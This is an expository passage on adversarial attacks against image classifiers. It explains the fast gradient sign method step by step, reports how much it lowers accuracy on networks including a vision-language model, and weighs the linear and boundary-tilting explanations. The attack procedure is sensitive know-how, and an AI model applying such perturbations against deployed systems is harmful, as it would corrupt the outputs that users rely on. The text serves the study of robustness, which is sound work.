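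The same numerical budget can therefore allow very different attacks under different norms. In *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025) attacked ResNet-56, a convolutional network that labels 94.37% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. With an L∞ budget of 64/255, FGSM cut its accuracy to 20.9%. A single step with an L1 budget of 64/255 changed one input value per image and left the accuracy at 92.88%.

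### Targets, clipping and the full procedure

To aim for a chosen label $t$, the attacker lowers the loss for that label, which reverses the sign:

$$x'=x-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,t))$$

With two classes this is the same step as before, but with 1,000 it can be quite different. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) note that an untargeted attack on ImageNet can produce an uninteresting error, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They preferred to target the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, which usually looks nothing like the original. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, also from 2016, they use a randomly chosen target as well.

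The step can push a pixel below black or above white, so implementations usually clip the result to the valid range. Under the linear approximation, the clipped step is still the best one available. Each pixel can move within an interval that ends at either the budget or the edge of the valid range, and the best choice is always one of the two ends. A clipped L2 step is not generally the best, because clipping a pixel leaves part of the L2 budget unused that could have gone to other pixels.

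The whole attack takes five operations:

1. Run the network on $x$ and compute the loss for the label $y$, or for the target $t$.
2. Backpropagate the loss to the pixels to get the gradient.
3. Replace every entry of the gradient by its sign and multiply by ε.
4. Add the result to $x$, or subtract it if there is a target, and clip.
5. Run the network on the new image to see which label it now gets.

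An attacker who doesn't know the correct label can use the network's prediction in the first operation. The gradient does not depend on ε, so the attacker can try many budgets for one image by repeating only the last three operations.

Clipping matters most on MNIST, where most pixels are already fully black. When Korotkova and Katrutsa ran FGSM on MNIST digits, it changed an average of 476 of the 784 pixels. The others probably stayed the same because of clipping, since about half of the steps on black pixels would make them darker than black.

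*Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) gives the FGSM formula without the sign function. As printed, the formula describes a step along the gradient itself, with a length that depends on how steep the loss is. The omission is probably a misprint, since the method is named after the sign.

### The 100-input classifier again

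The linear classifier from the last section had a score of 2, with ten large weights and ninety small ones. Its weight vector had an L1 norm of 6 and an L2 norm of 1. FGSM moves every input by ε against the sign of its weight, so the score falls by $6\epsilon$ and reaches the boundary at $\epsilon=1/3$. All 100 inputs have then moved by 1/3, so the perturbation has an L2 length of $\sqrt{100}/3\approx3.33$. The nearest-point solutions from the last section are much shorter.

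| Solution | Change to each large-weight input | Change to each small-weight input | L∞ norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest point, no box | 0.6 | 0.067 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Nearest point, with box | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.5 | 2.24 |
| FGSM | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 3.33 |

*Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015) gives the general formulas for a linearised network. The smallest L2 perturbation follows the gradient, and its length is the gap to be closed divided by the gradient's L2 norm. The smallest L∞ perturbation follows the sign of the gradient, and its size is the same gap divided by the gradient's L1 norm. For the 100-input classifier, these sizes are $2/1$ and $2/6$.

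The extra length of the FGSM step comes from the ninety small-weight inputs, which account for 90% of its squared length but only half of the fall in the score. The nearest-point solution without the box constraint gets 1.8 points of the 2-point fall from the ten large-weight inputs.

For any linear classifier with $n$ inputs, the FGSM step to the boundary is $\sqrt n\,\|w\|_2/\|w\|_1$ times as long as the shortest path. The ratio here is 1.67. It would be 1 if all the weights had the same size, and it approaches $\sqrt n$ when one weight dominates the rest.

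### Why the step is exact for logistic regression

Logistic regression is a linear classifier with two classes, trained on the cross-entropy loss. If the label $y$ is 1 or −1 and the score is $s=w^\top x+b$, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-ys})$. This depends on the image only through $ys$, and it rises whenever $ys$ falls. No perturbation within the budget can lower $ys$ by more than $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, and FGSM lowers it by exactly that amount. The worst loss that anyone can cause within the budget is therefore

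$$\ln\left(1+e^{\,\epsilon\|w\|_1-ys}\right)$$

(Goodfellow and colleagues print this formula with $y$ also multiplying the term $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, which is correct only for $y=1$.)

The direction is exact, but the tangent underestimates how much the loss rises. In the 100-input example, the loss for class A starts at 0.13. For $\epsilon=1/3$, the tangent predicts a rise of 0.24, while the true rise is 0.57, because the logistic loss curves upwards. This error doesn't affect the attack, since no other permitted perturbation would raise the loss more.

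Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. The model mislabelled 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits altered by an FGSM step with $\epsilon=0.25$. The perturbation followed the signs of the weights, reversed for one of the two digits, and people wouldn't connect it with 3s and 7s.

With three or more classes, FGSM can fail to change the label even when every score is linear and another step within the budget would succeed. Suppose the attacker can change only one input, by at most 0.7, and the correct class leads class B by 1 and class C by 3. Each unit of increase in the input narrows B's deficit by 1 and widens C's by 5, and a decrease does the reverse. FGSM raises the input because B starts out about seven times as probable as C, which gives it more influence on the gradient despite C's faster change. B still trails by 0.3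 at +0.7, so the label doesn't change, although lowering the input by 0.7 would have put C ahead by 0.5.

### The first results

Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM on several kinds of classifier. In the table, confidence means the average probability a classifier assigned to its wrong labels.

| Classifier | Data | ε | Error | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
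| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | – |
| Deep Boltzmann machine | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | – |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Without an attack, a maxout network of this kind mislabelled about 1% of test digits. The deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model that learns what digits look like as well as how to label them, mislabelled 0.88%, also without an attack. Neither averaging several networks nor generative training offered much protection. In the RBF (radial basis function) network, each class responds only near a learned centre. The attack still made it mislabel more than half of the digits, but with much lower confidence.

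The maxout networks' high confidence is partly due to how FGSM works. FGSM always uses its full budget, so it can land far inside the wrong class. The L-BFGS attack keeps the smallest change that works, so it tends to stop just over the boundary, where two classes are almost equally probable.

The best-known example from the paper is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, labelled it correctly with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step with $\epsilon=0.007$, the network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look identical to a person. This is one image, so it doesn't show how often the attack succeeds on ImageNet.

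The budgets of 0.25 and 0.007 are on different scales. MNIST values run from 0 to 1, so 0.25 is about 64 of the 255 grey levels in an image file, enough to cover the black background with visible grey speckle. Goodfellow and colleagues chose 0.007 because it matched the smallest step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts pixels to real numbers. Each pixel of the panda therefore changed by about one grey level, which the eye can't pick out in a textured photograph. The CIFAR-10 budget is on a third scale, because the researchers preprocessed the images until their values had a standard deviation of about 0.5. The budget is a fifth of that standard deviation, so it isn't directly comparable with later budgets on raw pixels.

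Goodfellow and colleagues defended the large MNIST budget by arguing that each pixel encodes little more than ink or no ink, so a classifier ought to tolerate a change of a quarter of the range in either direction, as human readers do. But a much smaller budget would have been enough to fool the softmax classifier. Korotkova and Katrutsa trained a similar one with 92.68% accuracy on ordinary digits. FGSM reduced this to 85.56% at $\epsilon=0.01$, 16.62% at 0.05 and 0.44% at 0.1.

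In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues reported the attack's success rates on ImageNet in two papers. For *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, they attacked Inception v3 on all 50,000 validation images. Changing each value by two grey levels halved the model's accuracy. Larger budgets did little further damage up to 32 levels, but accuracy then fell to almost zero at 128 levels, where people couldn't recognise the pictures either. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reported an error of 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 levels.

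The plateau is hard to explain with the linear approximation to the loss. The predicted rise in the loss is 16 times larger at a budget of 32 levels than at 2, yet about a third of the images were still classified correctly throughout that range. For many of these images, the prediction was probably far too high at the larger budgets.

### How the two attacks compare

| | L-BFGS attack | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
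| Fixed in advance | the wrong label | the budget ε |
| Optimised | length of the change, with a loss term for the label | the loss |
| Norm | L2 | L∞ |
| Method | repeated search over the image and over $c$ | closed formula from the tangent |
| Gradient evaluations per image | typically hundreds | 1 |
| What a success gives | an upper bound on the L2 distance to an error | proof of an error within ε |

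FGSM computes one gradient per image. L-BFGS needs at least one per step, so trying ten values of the constant, with Tabacof and Valle's limit of 150 steps for each, could take 1,500 gradients for one image. Wiyatno and colleagues report that L-BFGS takes more than 30 times as long as DeepFool, which itself computes several rounds of gradients.

Fast attacks still have practical value on current hardware. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran FGSM on ten images for each of 14 classifiers in a total of 19.4 seconds on one H100 GPU. AutoAttack, a standard set of much more thorough attacks, took 5.4 hours for 1,000 images on a single large classifier. That is about 0.14 seconds per image for FGSM and 19 seconds for AutoAttack, although the classifiers were not the same.

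FGSM is fast, but it produces larger perturbations than slower attacks do. On ImageNet, *DeepFool* (2015) reports average perturbations about ten times smaller than those of FGSM. The L-BFGS attack nearly matches DeepFool, so its perturbations are probably much smaller than FGSM's too. Some of this gap comes from the choice of norm. As the 100-input example shows, a step that is optimal in L∞ can be much longer than necessary in L2, even when the linear approximation is exact.

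A failure also means something different for each attack. The L-BFGS attack has no budget, so a solution exists whenever any valid image gets the target label. If the attack finds nothing, the optimiser got stuck or the search over $c$ failed.

FGSM can fail even when there is an adversarial example within the budget, because it tests only one point, a corner of the box of permitted images, and a box in $n$ dimensions has $2^n$ corners. The loss may curve away from its tangent before the step ends, or the gradient may point towards the wrong rival class, as in the one-input example. The sign discards the size of the gradient, but if the computed gradient is exactly zero, as it was for the distilled networks in the last section, the sign is also zero and the image doesn't change.

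A network can look robust when tested with FGSM even if adversarial examples exist within the budget for most images. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) tested ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, on images that it had labelled correctly, with an L∞ budget of 0.1. The network still labelled 91.16% of them correctly after FGSM, but only 8.4% after a multi-step attack with the same budget.

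### One-step results on recent models

FGSM still sharply lowers the accuracy of networks built long after 2014. Korotkova and Katrutsa fine-tuned a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them together, to 97.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10. An FGSM step of 8/255, or eight grey levels, reduced this to 22.58%. ResNet-56 was less accurate on ordinary images but kept 50.72% accuracy at the same budget.

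| ε | Vision transformer | ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|
| no attack | 97.28% | 94.37% |
| 8/255 | 22.58% | 50.72% |
| 16/255 | 15.98% | 41.54% |
| 32/255 | 13.24% | 32.6% |
| 64/255 | 12.67% | 20.9% |

This isn't a fair comparison of the two designs. The transformer takes enlarged images, so the attack could alter 150,528 values in its input but only 3,072 in the ResNet's. The networks' parameter counts also differ a hundredfold.

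The method also applies to vision-language models, which take an image and a question and generate an answer. The loss can be the average negative log-probability of the tokens (words or word fragments) in the correct answer. The attacker backpropagates this loss to the image and takes the sign of the gradient, as before.

In *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model from 2023, on four sets of questions. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct.

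| Questions about | No attack | FGSM | Multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs containing text (TextCaps) | 52% | 39% | 19% |
| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | 17% | 11% | 9% |
| Scanned receipts (SROIE) | 9% | 2% | 3% |
| Birds (CUB) | 58% | 64% | 54% |

Accuracy on TextCaps clearly fell, though much less than the transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10. A second model, VisCoT-7B, dropped from 56% to 37% accuracy on the same questions. The rise from 58% to 64% on the bird questions probably means little. All the accuracies Xu and colleagues report for this set are even numbers, which suggests that it had only 50 questions. The rise would then be three more correct answers, and ordinary blur and random noise produced similar rises.

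FGSM is a poor way to rank models by robustness, at least when the tester has few images. Wang and colleagues ranked 38 classifiers and vision-language models by their resistance to a 50-step attack, comparing only models that faced the same task and norm. They then ranked them again using FGSM on ten unlabelled public images. On average, the two rankings agreed on 47.8% of pairs, about as often as a coin toss would. The small sample may explain part of the disagreement, because their measure counts a tie as a disagreement, and a group of 14 models must contain ties if each model's score is the number of images out of ten on which the attack fails.

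## The linear explanation: many small changes adding up

An FGSM step changes every input value by a tiny amount and can still overturn a confident label. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a short argument about dot products. It starts from the precision of the input. An 8-bit image file can't record differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to treat two images differently if they differ by less than that at every pixel. A linear classifier may do so anyway. Its score for a perturbed image, leaving out the constant, is

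$$w^\top(x+\eta)=w^\top x+w^\top\eta$$

The second term is largest when every $\eta_i$ has size ε and the same sign as $w_i$. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the score then shifts by

$$\epsilon\|w\|_1=\epsilon\,m\,n$$

The budget ε doesn't depend on $n$, but the shift in the score grows with $n$. In a photograph with 150,528 values, a change of 0.001 to each value moves the score by about 150 times the average size of a weight. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages in pictures. The added pattern is faint, but it can affect the score more than much stronger patterns in the image because it matches the weights.

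Karpathy (2015), in the blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. A classifier has ten inputs with values between −4 and 5, and every weight is 1 or −1. For one input vector the score is −3, which gives class 1 a probability of 5%. Moving each input by 0.5 in the direction of its weight's sign adds 0.5 to the score ten times, which raises the score to 2 and the probability to 88%. If the signs of the ten changes were random, most would cancel, and the typical shift in the score would be only 1.6.

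### Three claims in one explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues draw three conclusions from this argument, and each needs its own evidence.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" states that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is "sufficient to cause adversarial examples". Read literally, this means that every linear classifier with enough input dimensions has them. Elsewhere the paper claims only that a linear model *can* have them, which one such model is enough to establish.

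"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that the primary cause of neural networks' vulnerability is their linear nature. Engineers chose ReLUs, maxout units and LSTMs (a design for processing sequences) because nearly linear parts are easy to train, and they tune sigmoid networks to keep the units mostly where the sigmoid is almost straight. The parts are indeed nearly linear, but a long chain of them can still form a strongly curved function.

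Goodfellow and colleagues also tested the claim on whole networks. Linear scores keep growing as the input moves away from the data, so a nearly linear network should give confident answers to meaningless inputs. They fed 10,000 images of Gaussian noise to classifiers trained on MNIST and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5. A softmax classifier with no hidden layers made errors on 59.8% of the images, a maxout network on 98.35%, and an RBF network, whose units respond only near a learned centre, on none. The results fit the prediction, but the noise images were much further from the data than adversarial examples are. The noise had a typical L2 length of 28, while an FGSM step on MNIST with $\epsilon=0.25$ has a length of at most 7.

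Goodfellow and colleagues argue that one step works because the network is nearly linear, and they count the success of FGSM as evidence for this view. If a network is nearly linear across the range of allowed perturbations and its gradient is large enough, one step will fool it. Inferring near-linearity from the attack's success is weaker, because the loss only has to rise far enough along one line, and a curved function can do that too. A network could also be perfectly linear and resist the attack because its gradient is small. Linearity might therefore explain why adversarial examples are easy to find without explaining why they are so close to the original inputs.

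### Whether the score keeps pace with the shift

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, attack the dot-product argument itself. A large shift doesn't change the label if the score is larger still. What counts is the ratio

$$\frac{\epsilon\|w\|_1}{|w^\top x|}$$

and the label changes only if this exceeds 1. Tanay and Griffin argue that if the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as $n$ grows, the score grows in proportion to $n$ as well. The ratio then stays constant, and extra dimensions make no difference.

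Whether this is right depends on how the weights line up with the image. Suppose every weight has size 1, every pixel differs from mid-grey by 0.25 in one direction or the other, and the score measures pixel values relative to mid-grey. If every pixel's difference from mid-grey has the same sign as its weight, the contributions add up and the score is $0.25n$. If the signs are unrelated, most contributions cancel and the score is typically about $0.25\sqrt n$ in size. The shift is $\epsilon n$ in both cases. The table uses a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels.

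| Inputs | Shift | Score, aligned | Ratio, aligned | Typical score, unaligned | Ratio, unaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 7.8 | 196 | 0.04 | 7 | 1.1 |
| 3,072 | 31 | 768 | 0.04 | 14 | 2.2 |
| 40,000 | 400 | 10,000 | 0.04 | 50 | 8 |
| 150,528 | 1,505 | 37,632 | 0.04 | 97 | 15.5 |

Tanay and Griffin are right about the aligned case. In the unaligned case the dimension argument still holds, but the ratio grows more slowly, like $\sqrt n$. Karpathy's ten inputs are close to unaligned. They contribute 10 points in favour of class 1 and 13 against, for a score of −3. If all of them had counted against class 1, the score would have been −23, and the same perturbation would have raised it only to −18.

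A trained classifier needs some alignment to do better than guessing, but in high dimension a very faint alignment is enough for good accuracy. Suppose two classes differ by a shift of $\pm a$ in every pixel, following the signs of the weights, and each pixel also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. The signal contributes $an$ to the score and the noise contributes about $0.25\sqrt n$. The classifier gets about 98% of images right once the signal is twice the noise, which happens at $a=0.5/\sqrt n$. For 784 inputs that shift is 4.6 grey levels, and for 150,528 inputs it is a third of a grey level.

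An attacker can cancel the signal with $\epsilon=a$. So a classifier of large photographs can be accurate and still fail after a change that nobody could see. It can also be accurate and robust, if the classes differ by more than this in each pixel. High dimension makes fragile but accurate classifiers possible without making every accurate classifier fragile. (Neighbouring pixels in real images are also much alike, so the effective number of independent inputs is well below $n$.)

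### Two experiments with enlarged images

Tanay and Griffin tested their objection on MNIST 3s and 7s, which they enlarged from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, giving 51 times as many inputs. They filled in the new pixels by interpolation, added random noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel at both sizes, and trained a linear SVM on each set. Both SVMs mislabelled 2.7% of the test digits. Tanay and Griffin then moved the digits along the weight vector, towards the other class, until each SVM got 99% of them wrong. The L2 length of this change was 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, but the root-mean-square change per pixel was almost the same, at 0.164 and 0.155.

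The test's design makes this result likely. Interpolated pixels repeat their neighbours' information, and a regularised SVM spreads each original weight over the pixels that replace it. The score stays the same and the L2 distance grows by a factor of 200/28, which predicts a length of 33. The experiment therefore covers the aligned case, and can't show what happens when extra pixels add new detail or when training leaves the weights less orderly.

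Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) got the opposite result with deep networks in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks with similar designs and equal numbers of parameters at each size. Accuracy didn't depend on image size, but the average L1 norm of the input gradient grew in proportion to $\sqrt n$, which rises eightfold from the smallest size to the largest. A multi-step attack with a fixed budget also succeeded more often on larger images.

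A single copied pixel shows how both results can be right. Suppose that two copies replace a pixel that had a weight of 1. The copies can have weights $0.5+u$ and $0.5-u$ for any $u$, because they hold the same value in every training image and $u$ cancels. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so $u$ keeps its random initial value. An attacker, however, can change the copies separately. The shift is then $\epsilon$ if $u$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and $2|u|\epsilon$ otherwise.

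An SVM penalises large weights, which drives $u$ to zero. The networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues probably kept many such leftovers from their random initial weights. Two of their observations fit this account:

- During training, the gradient norm fell on the training images but rose on the test images, and the gap widened with $\sqrt n$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks tend to keep their initial gradients away from the training points.
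- Adversarial training with a multi-step attack made the growth with $\sqrt n$ slower, and strong enough training removed it. The networks then behaved as if they first shrank each picture back to its original size.

Copying pixels adds no information, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tried shrinking 256 × 256 photographs from a 12-class selection of ImageNet. Vulnerability depended on image size in much the same way. After adversarial training, however, the extra detail helped, and the full-size photographs gave a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability than the shrunken ones.

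### Why the growth is √n

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trace the rate to how programmers choose a network's initial weights. A unit with $n$ inputs normally gets random weights with a variance proportional to $1/n$, which keeps signals about the same size as they pass through the layers. The average weight size $m$ then shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so the shift $\epsilon mn$ grows like $\sqrt n$ while the score stays about the same size. This is the unaligned case with the weights rescaled. The linear growth that Goodfellow and colleagues described assumes that $m$ stays fixed as inputs are added.

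Making all the initial weights smaller would reduce the gradient, but it would also weaken the signal until a deep network could no longer learn.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the $\sqrt n$ rate for ReLU networks of any depth with random initial weights, whether fully connected or convolutional. The proof treats each ReLU as switching off half of its inputs independently of the weights. It doesn't cover residual networks, in which a layer's input is added to its output, although the authors expect the same principle to apply. Replacing strided layers, which skip positions in the image, with average pooling reduces the gradients. The rate is the same for L∞, L2 and L1 attacks if each budget allows the same typical change per pixel. (A growing gradient doesn't by itself prove that one step changes the label, which takes further theorems about random networks.)

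These experiments used very small budgets. The size comparisons used 0.08% of the pixel range, or a fifth of a grey level. In a separate experiment, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with several kinds of regularisation and attacked them with a budget of 1.3 grey levels. The average size of a network's gradient predicted almost exactly how many of its classifications the attack would change, regardless of the regularisation method. Because the gradient is the linear part of a network's response, this is good evidence that the linear part matters most at that distance. The result may not hold at 8 or 16 grey levels, where curvature can have a larger effect.

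Other theoretical work studies the effect of dimension in the data instead of the classifier. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) derives limits on robustness that apply to every classifier. The limits depend on how the images of each class are distributed, how strong the attacker is and which norm is used to measure the change. They can be severe for complex classes in high dimension.

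Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that such results need data spread fairly evenly over the input dimensions, whereas pixels become more correlated as resolution rises. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) supports the objection, finding that natural image classes are strongly concentrated in small parts of the input space, which makes the theory inconclusive for them. Shafahi and colleagues themselves call the question in their title ill-posed, partly because nobody knows the exact distribution of real images.

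### A linear classifier with no adversarial examples

To show that linearity isn't sufficient to produce adversarial examples, Tanay and Griffin created two classes of 100 × 100 images. The left half of every image is random noise. The right half is solid black in one class and solid white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class separated the classes perfectly, even on new images. Its weights were near zero on the left and nearly equal on the right.

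The smallest change that fools this SVM turns the right half of the image mid-grey. It alters 5,000 pixels by 0.5 each, an L2 length of 35, and a person would also place the result halfway between the classes. Doubling the change produces an ordinary image of the other class. The SVM and a human observer agree at every step, so there is no adversarial example.

This SVM is exactly linear and has 10,000 inputs, which refutes the literal claim that linearity and many inputs are sufficient for adversarial examples. The weaker claim, that linear models can have adversarial examples, still stands. Tanay and Griffin admit that the problem is very artificial, but they object that the linear explanation doesn't predict which classes of images will have adversarial examples. The alignment of the weights does distinguish these classes. In the half-noise images, every pixel that affects the score carries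 a strong signal, so the score is as large as it could be for those weights.

### Visible attacks on digits, invisible ones on photographs

Tanay and Griffin also question the evidence from linear classifiers. The attack that raised the logistic regression's error to 99% on 3s and 7s changes the images visibly. They also think, unlike Goodfellow and colleagues, that people can connect the pattern of these changes with the two digits, because the model's weights look like the average 3 minus the average 7.

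That difference is the weight vector of a nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose mean image is closer. Tanay and Griffin find it unsurprising that such a visible and partly meaningful pattern fools a simple classifier, but they doubt that this explains how invisible, fine-grained noise like the panda's perturbation fools a deep network.

However, this comparison changes both the classifier and the data, from a linear classifier on digits to a deep network on photographs. On digits alone, the difference between the classifiers mostly disappears. Szegedy and colleagues' weakly regularised linear classifier was about as easy to fool as their sigmoid networks, and Goodfellow and colleagues attacked their maxout network and logistic regression with perturbations of the same size, large enough to see.

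Karpathy shrank 1.2 million ImageNet photographs to 64 × 64 pixels, or 12,288 input values, and trained a softmax classifier with no hidden layers on them. His best model classified 3.0% of images correctly, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. To make the model classify any picture as a goldfish, he added a small multiple of its weights for the goldfish class to the pixels.

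The result depended on how strongly he regularised the model. With strong regularisation, the weights formed smooth, blurry templates, accuracy was 1.6%, and the altered images looked noticeably different from the originals. With very weak regularisation, accuracy was 2.8%, and the model gave the wrong label with 100% confidence to images that looked virtually unchanged.

The experiment shows that invisible attacks require neither depth nor nonlinearity, although a model that mislabels 97% of photographs is a poor proxy for a good deep network. Whether an attack is visible seems to depend more on the images and the regularisation than on whether the classifier is linear.

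Karpathy's intuition is that regularisation makes the weights smaller, so the image has to change more to move the score. This can't be the whole reason, because shrinking all the weights and constants by the same factor doesn't move the decision boundaries. Regularisation must also have changed the direction of the weights.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin's own theory is about that direction. Digit images vary a lot along some directions in their 784-dimensional space and very little along others, so they occupy only a thin region of it. A boundary can separate two classes correctly within that region and still tilt so far that it passes close to images from both.

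A flat wall can separate two groups of dots on a sheet of paper. Whether it stands upright or leans almost flat, it separates the dots identically as long as it meets the paper along the same line. But if the wall leans, a dot beneath it can reach it by a short move up off the paper. All the dots are at the same height, so the data don't show this.

To measure the lean, Tanay and Griffin reflect images in the boundary. If $c$ is the classifier's weight vector scaled to length 1 and $d(x)$ is the signed distance from the image to the boundary, the mirror image is

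$$m(x)=x-2\,d(x)\,c$$

An image's reflection across the classifier's decision boundary is the nearest image that gets the opposite label with equal confidence. Tanay and Griffin say that a classifier has no adversarial examples if reflection turns each class exactly into the other. Images that are half noise and half solid black or white meet this condition, because reflection swaps black and white and leaves the noise unchanged.

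Hardly any real pair of classes meets it, so they also define a degree of failure. Let $i$ and $j$ be the mean images of the two classes. The adversarial strength for the first class is

$$s=\arctan\frac{\|j-m(i)\|}{\|i-m(i)\|}$$

The numerator is the distance between the reflected mean and the other class's mean, and the denominator is the distance between the original mean and its reflection. If the boundary passes through the midpoint between the two class means, $s$ is the angle between the classifier's weight vector and that of the nearest-centroid classifier. Adversarial examples are weakest when this angle is 0° and become arbitrarily strong as it approaches 90°.

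In a later paper, Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, express the same idea as a distance. For two classes of equal size, the average signed distance from the images to the boundary, which counts misclassified images as negative, is

$$d_{\text{adv}}=\tfrac12\,\|j-i\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle to the nearest-centroid classifier.

A large angle need not cost much accuracy. Suppose that the data follow a normal distribution centred on the boundary, with variance $v$ across the boundary and a much smaller variance $v_z$ along the direction in which it leans. Increasing the lean from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$ changes this fraction of the labels:

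$$\frac1\pi\left[\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v}}\,\tan\theta_1\right)-\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v}}\,\tan\theta_0\right)\right]$$

With a variance ratio of $10^{-6}$, Tanay and Griffin increase the boundary's lean from 9° to 81°, which changes only 0.2% of the labels. If the boundary leans in no other direction, the distance formula puts the average image about six times closer to it. The same formulas give the share of labels that a further lean would change.

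| Lean | Labels changed since 9° | How many times closer the boundary is |
|---|---|---|
| 81° | 0.2% | 6 |
| 89° | 1.8% | 57 |
| 89.9° | 17% | 570 |

So small variance lets the boundary lean strongly, but only up to a limit. The boundary can come arbitrarily close to the images without reducing accuracy only if it leans along a direction with no variance at all. The percentages are somewhat too high for well-separated classes, which have fewer images near the boundary than a single cloud centred on it.

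A small angle is reassuring only if the class means are visibly different, because the angle doesn't measure the distance between them. Suppose the independent noise in the earlier faint-signal example is normally distributed. Reflection then turns each class exactly into the other, so by Tanay and Griffin's condition there are no adversarial examples. Yet with 150,528 inputs, the reflection changes each pixel of an average image by only two-thirds of a grey level, and people would see two identical pictures with different labels. The formula for $d_{\text{adv}}$ captures this because it includes the distance between the means.

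### What makes a boundary lean

Tanay and Griffin attribute strong tilting to overfitting. They returned to the half-noise problem and replaced 5% of the images in each class with images made entirely of noise. Such an image contains no information about its label, so no classifier can have an error below 2.5% on new images. They trained one SVM with regularisation and one without.

| | With regularisation | Without regularisation |
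|---|---|---|
| Training error | 2.2% | 0% |
| Angle to the nearest-centroid classifier | 3° | 87° |
| Average distance to the boundary, from the formula | 34 | 1.6 |

The unregularised SVM found a direction that happened to separate the pure-noise images in the training set but didn't separate new ones. Its adversarial perturbations were barely visible, fine-grained and meaningless, much like the one added to the panda image. Both SVMs are linear and have 10,000 inputs, so neither linearity nor dimension can explain the difference between them.

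Tanay and Griffin trained SVMs on the MNIST 3s and 7s at seven levels of regularisation. The angle rose from 4° at the strongest level to 83° at the weakest. As regularisation weakened, the weights looked first like the difference of the class means, then like other smooth patterns, and finally like noise. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level. Up to that level, tilting improved accuracy, so better accuracy required accepting some vulnerability. Beyond it, further tilting only fitted chance features of the training set.

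They also sorted the remaining 783 directions by how much the digits vary along them. The well-regularised SVMs relied mainly on high-variance directions, and the overfitted ones relied increasingly on low-variance directions. None of their boundaries tilted along directions with zero variance, because there is nothing to overfit there. The leftover weights in enlarged images lie in exactly those directions. They are random initial weights that training never corrects, so a boundary can tilt without overfitting.

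The 2018 paper explains how a penalty on large weights reduces the angle. For an image at distance $d$ on the correct side of the boundary, the logistic loss is $\ln(1+e^{-\|w\|d})$. If $\|w\|$ is small, this is approximately

$$\ln 2-\tfrac12\|w\|\,d$$

If $\|w\|$ is small, every image affects training, and raising the average distance lowers the average loss. This turns the weights towards the nearest-centroid direction. If $\|w\|$ is large, correctly labelled images have almost no loss, so training concentrates on the remaining errors and the boundary tilts to correct them. This completes Karpathy's intuition, since keeping the weights small during training changes their final direction.

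Regularisation gives this protection only if it acts on the original, unscaled pixels. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled every pixel to the same variance before training, the SVM's test error fell to 1.2%, but the angle rose to 86°. The rescaling magnified pixels near the edge of the picture that rarely vary, and changing these pixels was enough to change the label without altering the digit.

They also tried whitening, which makes the variance equal in every direction. The SVM had a test error of 1.5%, and its adversarial examples lay about $10^{-18}$ from the originals, a difference too small for any image file to store. The distance was this small partly because rounding errors had given a tiny variance to directions that should have had none.

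### From flat boundaries to deep networks

Tanay and Griffin suggest that adversarial examples in deep networks come from a nonlinear form of tilting, also caused by overfitting. In 2016, their main evidence was that the perturbations look alike. In their 2018 paper, they tested the idea on LeNet, a small convolutional network, by raising its weight decay on MNIST from 0.0001 to 0.1. Test error fell from 1.6% to 1.2%, and in the ten examples they show, the perturbations became larger and easier to interpret.

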